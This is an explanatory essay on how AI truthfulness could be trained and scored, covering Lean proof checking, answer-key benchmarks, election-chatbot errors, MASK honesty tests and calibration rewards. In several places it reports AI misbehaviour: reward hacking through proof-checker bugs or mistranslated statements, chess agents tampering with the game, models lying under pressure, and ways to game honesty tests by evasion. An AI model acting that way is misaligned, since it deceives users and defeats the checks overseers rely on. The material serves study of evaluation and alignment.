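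A kernel bug is the same kind of flaw as the lagoon in CoastRunners, because a program trained to get proofs accepted would be rewarded for finding it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this unless explicitly asked to. Lean's developers decided not to rely on that. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) points out that errors could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. The team therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, because the same error is very unlikely to exist in both languages' tools.

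Bugs in a proof checker are also easier to recover from than most errors in a score, because anyone can recheck the stored proofs once the checker is fixed.

### AlphaProof's training loop

An exact check let Google DeepMind apply AlphaZero's method to mathematics in AlphaProof, which it described in *Nature* in November 2025. The board position becomes a list of statements still to prove, and a move becomes a tactic, a short Lean command that simplifies a statement or splits it into parts. A neural network with about three billion adjustable numbers suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search explores the promising tactics. When a tactic splits a statement, every part needs a proof, so the search judges the position by its hardest part.

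AlphaZero started from random play, but a random string of Lean commands almost never proves anything. So DeepMind first trained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of computer code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 individual proof steps that people had written for Mathlib.

AlphaProof needed problems to practise on. A chess program can always start another game, but mathematics has no standard supply of new theorems at the right difficulty. The developers collected about a million problems in ordinary language and had a language model translate each into Lean many times, which gave roughly 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. When Lean's kernel confirmed a result, the network trained on the successful steps, which let it solve harder problems in the next round.

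Many of the translations were wrong, but this hardly mattered for training. A mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement, so a proof or disproof of it is a correct example to learn from. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated large numbers of variations, such as special cases and simpler versions, and trained on them before returning to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five of more than 600 contestants solved completely. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The students had nine hours over two days, while AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem. People translated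 the contest problems into Lean by hand because here the translations had to be accurate.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Formal proofs used to take too much labour for most research. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Both were translations of proofs mathematicians already had.

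The proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 was of a theorem nobody had proved before. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every point where the function equals zero is a complex number with real part ½. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Nobody could have read it in a day, but the next day Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

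1. The formal statement says what the Riemann hypothesis says. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people had confirmed this.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, con-leche, its Rust translation and several other checkers all accepted it.

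For the first of these, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* in July 2025, sixteen months before there was a proof. Whoever or whatever wrote the proof therefore could not influence what had to be proved.

The checkers also worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, so anything harmful hidden in Alpöge's files could not have reached them. In the chess experiments where language-model agents tampered with the game, by contrast, the agents had access to the board.

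Checking the proof was quick for its length. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda checked the complete export in under 28 minutes on the day of the release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein compiled every file, searched the source for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and confirmed that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. His checks also covered the generalized hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a family of related functions.

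On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that it proves the same statements. He ran six checkers on it, which took five hours, and all six accepted it.

The kernel had checked the proof well before people understood it. Rubinstein had also been writing an explanation for human readers, with help from several AI models, but the November 22 draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove. The Lean files were only a start for a mathematician who wants to know why the hypothesis is true, but the kernel's check does not depend on anyone following the argument.

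### Where Lean proves that 2 − 3 = 0

The first of the four grounds was the only one that no program could settle. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended.

Subtraction is a good example. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and subtracting one from another has to give a natural number, so Lean's designers made the result 0 whenever it would otherwise be negative. The kernel correctly accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0, because the statement is true under this definition, even though most people mean something else by 2 − 3.

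The mismatch can make a false claim provable or a true claim fail. Suppose someone wants to state that an account can never go overdrawn, and writes that for all natural numbers a (the balance) and b (the payment), a − b ≥ 0. The intended claim is false, since a balance of 2 cannot cover a payment of 3, but the Lean statement has a trivial proof because every natural number is at least 0. The claim that (a − b) + b = a is true in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean it fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because 2 − 3 is 0 and so (2 − 3) + 3 is 3. Declaring a and b to be integers, which can be negative, makes the first statement false and the second true, as they should be.

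When a true claim becomes false as it is translated into formal language, people tend to notice, because nobody can prove it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty version uses "natural numbers", which include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false.

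The account example is more dangerous, because the proof goes through and the reader believes something Lean did not verify. An AI that chose its own translations and was rewarded for each one it proved would gain a lot of reward from such mistakes, even if the kernel worked perfectly. Another proof checker would not help, because the weak point in the score is the translation.

Some formal statements are much harder to check than others. The Riemann hypothesis takes few words to state once Mathlib has defined the zeta function. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions as of mid-November. An AI system from Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its author had met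 nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The post suggests that the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof succeeded. This is reasonable, since a badly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence than the kernel provides for the proof.

Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume it did.

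### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in English or another human language, and a formal proof of the same theorem does not show that the written one is right. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes this argument about OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. The paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI that has to produce something Lean accepts can repair a bad step or take another route, so the Lean proof can be valid while the text it came from has a gap. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it does not rule out reliable translation of most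 ordinary papers, but it does mean that no translator can have the kind of guarantee that con-leche has.

The alternative is to grade the written proof directly. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses a language model as the grader. Human experts scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (right overall, with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The grader learned to predict these scores and also had to list the faults it found. Because it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults, DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real. The average quality of the grader's reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

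The model that writes the proofs also has to grade them. About three quarters of its reward depends on the grader's score for the proof, and one quarter on how well the model assessed that proof itself. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 out of 1 if the model accurately says it is worthless, but earns nothing if the model calls it perfect. This self-assessment resembles pLDDT, except that AlphaFold's estimate was corrected against a laboratory measurement, while this one is corrected against another model's opinion. When the grader misses an error, the model loses reward for honestly reporting it.

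The method works well on contest problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. Its training didn't require problems to be translated into Lean, so it could use any problem written in words.

Errors are harder to find in research papers. Within weeks of OpenAI's release, three of the 722 papers had to be withdrawn because of a sign error (a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse). None of the three had come with Lean code.

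## What truthful question-answering lacks by comparison

Chess, protein structure prediction and formal mathematics each satisfied the five requirements in a different way, and none of them did so perfectly. Question-answering is harder to place because so much depends on the question. The three domains and the four sample questions compare like this:

| | Ground truth | Faithful check | Cheap repetition | Graded score | Material to learn from |
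|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | The rules define a win | Exact | Yes, over 1,000 games a second | Win, draw or loss, averaged over many games | Unlimited self-play |
| Protein structures | A laboratory measurement, usually of one state | Close | Scoring is cheap, but a new measurement takes months or years | Yes, atom by atom | About 170,000 structures, plus billions of sequences |
| Formal proofs | Exact once someone has fixed the statement | The kernel, apart from rare bugs | Yes | Accepted or rejected, averaged over many attempts | Lean's library and millions of translated problems |
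| What was the US poverty rate in 2020? | The official figure | Compare with the figure | Yes | Distance from the figure | Published statistics |
| Will the 2030 rate be lower? | None until the figure comes out | Only over many forecasts | No, each result takes years | Yes, if the forecaster gives a probability | Past events |
| Does the bison-and-broccoli study hold? | Experts disagree | None that both sides accept | No, a trial takes years | Hard to define | Disputed studies |
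| Did you check that citation or guess? | A fact about the model, only partly on record | Logs cover part of it | Yes | Hard to define | Logs of the model's own work |

The question about 2020 has about as exact a target as chess. If every question were like it, developers could train truthfulness much as they trained AlphaZero. But even recorded facts get messy when someone tries to write down thousands of them.

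### Answer keys for simple facts

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short questions. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would never change. The question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. They had to ask which city or which company instead. A second person answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched.

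To check the resulting key, the researchers had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader, a language model that compares each reply with the key, marked 56 answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that the grader had rejected 15 correct answers and that 13 others were the third person's mistakes. The remaining 28 exposed faults in the questions or the key, so the researchers estimated an error rate of about 3 percent. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. For others, good sources disagreed, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

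The grader did better in a separate check, where the researchers disagreed with only 2 of its 300 verdicts. But short replies to questions with one answer are about the easiest thing for a model to grade.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the test to 1,000 questions. Many of those they removed were near-duplicates, including most of the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. At a later stage, they compared sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and dropped 145, or 12 percent, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That is four times OpenAI's estimate. Part of the difference is probably because they had been favouring questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a good model will "fail" any question whose answer key is faulty. Developers who train a model on the questions it still gets wrong would run into the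 same problem, because faulty answer keys account for a larger share of those questions as the model improves.

Haas and colleagues also changed the grading. The old instructions required numbers to match the key to the last significant figure, so a reply that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 counted as wrong when the key gave 2,111,578. Adding acceptable ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. They also told the grader to ignore everything but the direct answer. This makes the verdicts more consistent, but it lets a reply pass even if its other details are false.

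Haas and colleagues then ran 13 models on the finished test without search tools, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 55.6 out of 100. With search tools, models scored nearly perfectly. So by 2025 models could answer this kind of question if they could look it up, and faults in the answer key may account for many of the remaining errors. Newer tests restrict their questions in similar ways. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions limited to facts that Wikipedia supports and that either never change or carry a date.

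### Voting rules, where the official answer keeps changing

Questions about voting rules also have official answers. The office that runs an election publishes the registration deadline, so the correct date is rarely in dispute. But as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out, the rules vary by state and often by county, and can change between elections.

Before the US midterms of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven chatbots, using questions from Google's search suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that 13.9 percent of the October answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong, and that 5.9 percent had errors that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were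 outdated or wrong one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the web version.

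Other testers got very different error rates for election questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found verifiable errors in 6.9 percent of Google AI's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and in none in early 2026. A Forum AI test described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections. The tests covered different chatbots, questions and months, so some of the gap reflects real differences in how often the chatbots made errors.

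The two studies also differed in what they counted as an error. ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9 percent of its replies about who was running for governor, but States United recorded these replies as incomplete, not inaccurate, because everyone named was a candidate. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that counted incomplete and outdated answers together and found that they made up nearly a third of responses. Two people scoring the same chess game would never disagree about whether to count a checkmate.

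For some questions, the right answer also depends on who is asking. A chatbot that doesn't know a user's address can't say where that person's polling place is, so the best it can do is give the official lookup page. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88 percent of its replies to that question, but in only 34 percent of its replies to the others. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that several chatbots presented rules from one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them, and gave outdated information as current. A theorem stays proved and a measured protein structure stays useful for decades, but an answer key for voting rules can go out of date within weeks, and a model trained on the old key would learn to give old deadlines.

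### Checking can cost more than asserting

Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, put the same questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. For its first report, its staff marked the replies to 22 questions by hand, whereas AlphaZero got 44 million correctly scored games in nine hours.

Wei gives the example of an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write, and quotes the saying known as Brandolini's law, that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. A checker's small errors also add up over a long answer. Suppose a reply makes 40 true factual statements and a checker judges each one correctly 97 percent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts all 40 is about 30 percent (0.97^40). Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only short answers, and they left open whether a model that does well on those also writes accurate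 long ones.

Researchers disagree about whether checking is generally easier than producing. It's easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may have no practical way to find those factors. One reply is that the person checking can require the two primes along with the number, then confirm the answer with one multiplication. Most working arrangements are similar. An employer who can't follow a report asks for a clearer one, and a user could likewise ask a model for evidence with every claim.

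This helps only if the evidence supports the claim, which someone still has to check. States United cites a *New York Times* study from early 2026 in which Google's AI summaries often linked to sources that did not support their claims, with error rates of 37 to 56 percent depending on the model.

It is also usually harder to confirm that an answer contains no mistakes than to confirm a mistake someone has pointed out. If someone reports a security hole in a program, a programmer can usually verify it quickly, but confirming that the program has no holes means considering everything an attacker might try. Similarly, a false statement in an essay may be easy to recognize once someone has found it, but the reader has to check the whole essay to know that there isn't one. Checking is harder still if the writer has an incentive to deceive the reader, because the writer can put all its effort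 into hiding one mistake where the reader is least likely to look. Debate between AIs is an attempt to have an opponent search for these mistakes.

### No referee and no simulator

SimpleQA excludes disputed questions, and so does MASK, the honesty test by Ren and colleagues. That is sensible for a test, but it would rule out the bison-and-broccoli question. A developer could appoint a panel of nutrition scientists and use its majority verdict as the answer key. The score would then measure agreement with the panel, which is only a proxy for the truth, and if the majority is wrong, training would teach the model to repeat its mistake.

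Evans and colleagues accept that any mechanism for judging truth will make errors, because nobody fully knows what is true. They worry that a political faction could capture an official arbiter and use it for censorship or propaganda, or that the arbiter's view of the truth could become impossible to correct. They therefore propose a more modest standard that targets "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. A model would violate this standard by flatly stating that the diet works, but it could still describe the dispute and say which side looks stronger. A panel could apply this standard more reliably than it could settle the science, but the standard gives a model much less information about which answer is best.

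The 2030 poverty question has a different problem, which is that no program can run the American economy forward to 2030 and report the true poverty rate. A chess program can play a game to the end and determine the winner in well under a second. Economists have models that produce a poverty figure, but training against one would be like folding proteins with an inaccurate energy formula, where a stronger search only gets closer to the wrong answer. Self-play doesn't help either, since two copies of a language model can debate Michigan's registration deadline indefinitely without getting any new information about it.

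The question about the citation comes closest to having a simulator. A developer can rerun the model several times without the source and see whether it still gives the same citation. If it always does, it probably wasn't relying on the source. But this tests the model's general tendency, while the user asked what it did on one occasion.

### A key for truth and none for belief

Suppose somebody paid for a perfect answer key that covered every question and was always up to date. A program could then score truthfulness exactly, but it still could not score honesty, because the key would contain what is true and not what the model believes. A model that gives the right answer may have guessed. (Marking answers only right or wrong even encourages guessing, since "I don't know" earns nothing.)

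MASK gets around this by checking the model's statements against its own answers to neutral questions. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known true value, T. B is the belief the model gives in answer to neutral questions, and S is what it states under pressure. The model is inaccurate when B ≠ T and has lied when S ≠ B. For example, the 2020 poverty rate was 11.4 percent, so a model that believes this figure but writes in a press statement that the rate was below 5 percent has lied, even though its belief is accurate. A model that believes the rate was 4 percent and says so is honest but inaccurate.

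The researchers asked each neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they added two indirect questions. If the answers did not agree, they recorded no belief and could not count anything the model said as a lie. They pressured the model in several ways, such as asking it to continue a draft that already contained a falsehood or to stand by something false it had said earlier. They did not count evasive replies as lies either. Even so, none of the leading models whose results they broke down was openly honest in more than 46 percent of cases.

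B is itself an output, so calling it a belief may assume too much, but Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that it is meaningful. When they later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its answer matched their verdict 83.6 percent of the time. Larger models also gave more consistent answers to the neutral questions.

Results since then vary widely. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) used MASK's method and found that about 83 percent yielded to pressure, and that larger models and better reasoners were not reliably more honest. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a score of about 45 percent for Code World Model, a programming model from Meta, and similar scores for most of the comparison models. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3 percent, so low scores are not inevitable. These results fit Ren and colleagues' earlier suspicion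 that honesty depends more on how developers train a model than on its size.

Developers can also raise the score directly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adjusting the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B while it wrote raised its honesty score from 53.6 to as much as 81.2 percent, though the gains were smaller on questions about statistics. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes training that halved the lie rate on MASK questions in two models. One variant of the training produced a low lie rate in a model called QwQ, but partly because the model often failed to answer the question. Under pressure, it never finished its reasoning in 32 percent of cases, and about 10 percent of its replies answered a question it had made up.

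The grading in these tests is also noisier than in SimpleQA, because working out what a press statement asserts is harder than matching a date. When a second model checked 210 of the replies in the unlearning experiment, it agreed with the first grader on 89.5 percent of them, and the researchers attributed a few percent of any lie rate to grading errors. Ren and colleagues found similar agreement with hand labels, at 86 percent.

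Even with a perfect grader, MASK would be a risky training target. A model could avoid every lie by being evasive. It could also give the same false answer to the neutral question as it gives under pressure, so that S equals B and the test counts it as honest. For the same reason, MASK would miss a model that always says what people expect to hear. Ordinary human feedback has this weakness too, since an answer that satisfies the evaluator earns the same reward whether or not the model believes it. AlphaFold's confidence score did not, because training corrected it against a structure measured in a laboratory.

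### What an answer key costs

Of the three successful domains, only board games had their scoring from the start. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, and biologists had been adding to it for nearly fifty years when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. Even at three months per structure, its 170,000 structures took more than 40,000 years of laboratory work. Mathematicians likewise spent many years writing definitions and theorems for Lean's library before anyone could state the Riemann hypothesis in it. In 1970, protein prediction lacked a bank of measured answers, but only because nobody had yet done the work to build one.

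Some of what question-answering lacks may be like that. Wei points out that work done in advance can make later checks easier, and voting rules are a good candidate for such work. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now uses data from Democracy Works, which compiles registration deadlines and voting locations with state and local officials and watches for changes. Someone has to keep paying for that work because the rules will change again before the next election. A large enough trial might settle the argument about bison and broccoli, but it would be very expensive and take several years.

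The 2030 poverty rate can't be known before 2030, however much money is spent. It is less clear whether money could help establish what a language model believes. Biologists could measure a protein's shape long before anyone could predict it, so they knew what to put in an archive of protein structures. There is no agreed way to measure a language model's beliefs, and a similar archive can't be built until there is one.

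## The view that truth can be trained wherever answers can be checked

One view is that most of these gaps are unfinished engineering. On this view, a model can learn to be truthful about anything that someone can check, so developers should build more answer keys and automatic checks, and choose scoring formulas that give honest answers the highest scores.

### Verifier's law

Wei calls the general claim "verifier's law". The ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. ("Proportional" is loose, since nobody has a unit for verifiability.)

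Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. A typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can quickly confirm that the 11 fit and measure the outer hexagon, so the problem has all five properties on Wei's list. In 2025 he expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which Lean's kernel accepted in November 2026, fits Wei's broader law.

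Wei points out that the researchers working on the hexagon problem wanted only a single solution, so it didn't matter whether AlphaEvolve had learned anything it could use elsewhere. In that respect the problem is easier than question-answering, because a truthful model has to answer questions that no answer key contains. Karpathy writes that skills nobody can verify have to come from imitation or from the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed".

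Wei also cites AI benchmarks as evidence. Nearly all the popular ones are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But he adds that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, so we can't tell from this record how well AI learns tasks that are hard to check.

His strongest point is that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests, can make a task fully or partly checkable. For example, if the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous players is enough to check most replies, but someone still has to look up an obscure name.

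### Paying for "I don't know"

Even with a complete answer key, a developer must decide how many points each kind of reply earns. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual scoring teaches models to guess. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

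Some of these errors begin in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has hardly seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined worked this way, and the tenth might still rate "I don't know" below an answer with made-up details.

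Their remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 text gives 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 80 percent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 percent it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. A threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9.

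Because each question states its threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by becoming more cautious as the penalty rises. Researchers can check whether it does this without asking how confident it is. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call tests with stated thresholds "open rubric" evaluations. They want developers of existing benchmarks to adopt this format, because specialist hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards where companies compete.

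The same kind of formula can serve as a training reward. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" scored an amount r that the researchers varied. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" when p is above (1 + r)/2.

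| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / "I don't know" | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% | 15 / 6 / 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% | 0 / 0 / 100% |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a blind guess among four options earned as much on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. When it was 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5 percent before training to 10.3 percent. But its right answers also fell, from 67.5 to 48 percent, so nearly half of the answers it gave up would have been right. Abstaining on those questions still earned more, since its answers had less than a 65 percent chance of being right. Granite stopped answering altogether. It had been right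 only 46.8 percent of the time before training, so always abstaining earned more than always answering, although answering only the questions it knew would have earned even more. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

On open-ended mathematics, the reward for abstaining had no effect at first, because Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already sometimes produces. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained the model on examples with a random 30 percent of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, its wrong answers fell from 54 to 26 percent, and its right answers fell from 46 to 35 percent.

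### A reward for honest confidence

"I don't know" tells a user only that the model's confidence was below some threshold. A model could instead give an answer and a probability that the answer is right, and a proper scoring rule can reward it for getting that probability right. The best-known rule is the Brier score, which charges the squared error (q − c)². Here q is the stated probability, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance is p, the expected cost is

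p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The model's report doesn't affect the first term on the right-hand side, and the second term is zero only when q = p. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 1 gives a penalty of 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.30, so the model does better by reporting its doubt than by claiming certainty.

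A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its confidence honestly, even though the scorer checks only whether the answer was right. The model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to its answer being right. This works only if someone eventually learns the outcome. Errors in the answer key also carry over into the score, because the best report is the probability that the answer will be marked correct, which may differ from the probability that it is true.

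Used alone, the Brier score can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that gives an absurd answer with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated and receives no penalty, while an honest attempt with a 70 percent chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixed this by adding a point for correctness. Its method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 70 percent chance earns 0.49 on average, a 50 percent answer earns 0.25, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer with an honest confidence.

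Some other proper scoring rules would not work here. If q is the model's stated confidence, the logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, with no upper limit. A model that has a 50 percent chance of being right and reports it honestly gains 0.5 on average for correctness but loses 0.69 on the confidence score. It would score higher, with a total of zero, by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for proper scoring rules with bounded penalties, provided the reward for correctness is large enough.

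They trained a model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 questions that came with passages of text. They often removed one or both of the passages needed for the answer, so that the model would have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, the model got 63.0 percent of answers right and had a calibration error of 0.37, which equals its share of wrong answers, as expected from a model whose stated confidence is always 100 percent. With RLCR, its accuracy was 62.1 percent and its calibration error was 0.03.

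The reward accounted for most of this improvement. When the researchers told the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty, the error fell only to 0.34. A second model, trained only to predict whether the first was right, had an error of 0.07 on familiar questions, nearly as low as RLCR's.

On six other sets of questions, calibration error averaged 0.21 for RLCR, 0.46 for conventional training and 0.40 for the original model. Some of the benefit carried over, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is too large for a user to rely on the model's stated confidence. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, so their probabilities added up to more than 1.

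In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) had a model give several answers at once, each with its own probability. For a patient who was underweight, feverish and coughing blood, it gave tuberculosis 40 percent, pneumonia 30 percent and bronchitis 30 percent. On a set of medical cases, its lists of three diagnoses contained more correct ones than three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR, but its first answer was right only 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the RLCR model. This format would suit a disputed question such as the one about bison and broccoli, though training on that question would still require an answer key.

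### Checking answers against web pages

Most questions have no answer key, but many have relevant web pages. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used such pages to build a reward called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). They stored up to ten pages for each training question. When the model in training answered, a program retrieved the most relevant passages, and a larger language model checked whether they contradicted the answer. The reward was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

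In long answers by Qwen3-8B, the share of false or unsupported claims fell from 61.9 to 37.5 percent. Its biographies shrank from 30 claims to about 14 on average, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mainly dropped errors.

The researchers also tested the model on short questions and allowed it to answer "I don't know". On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it abstained on 55.2 percent, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent, though about 60 percent of those answers were still wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it abstained on 27.5 percent, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4 to 60.9 percent. When the researchers made the model answer every question, it did as well as before training, so the training hadn't erased its factual knowledge.

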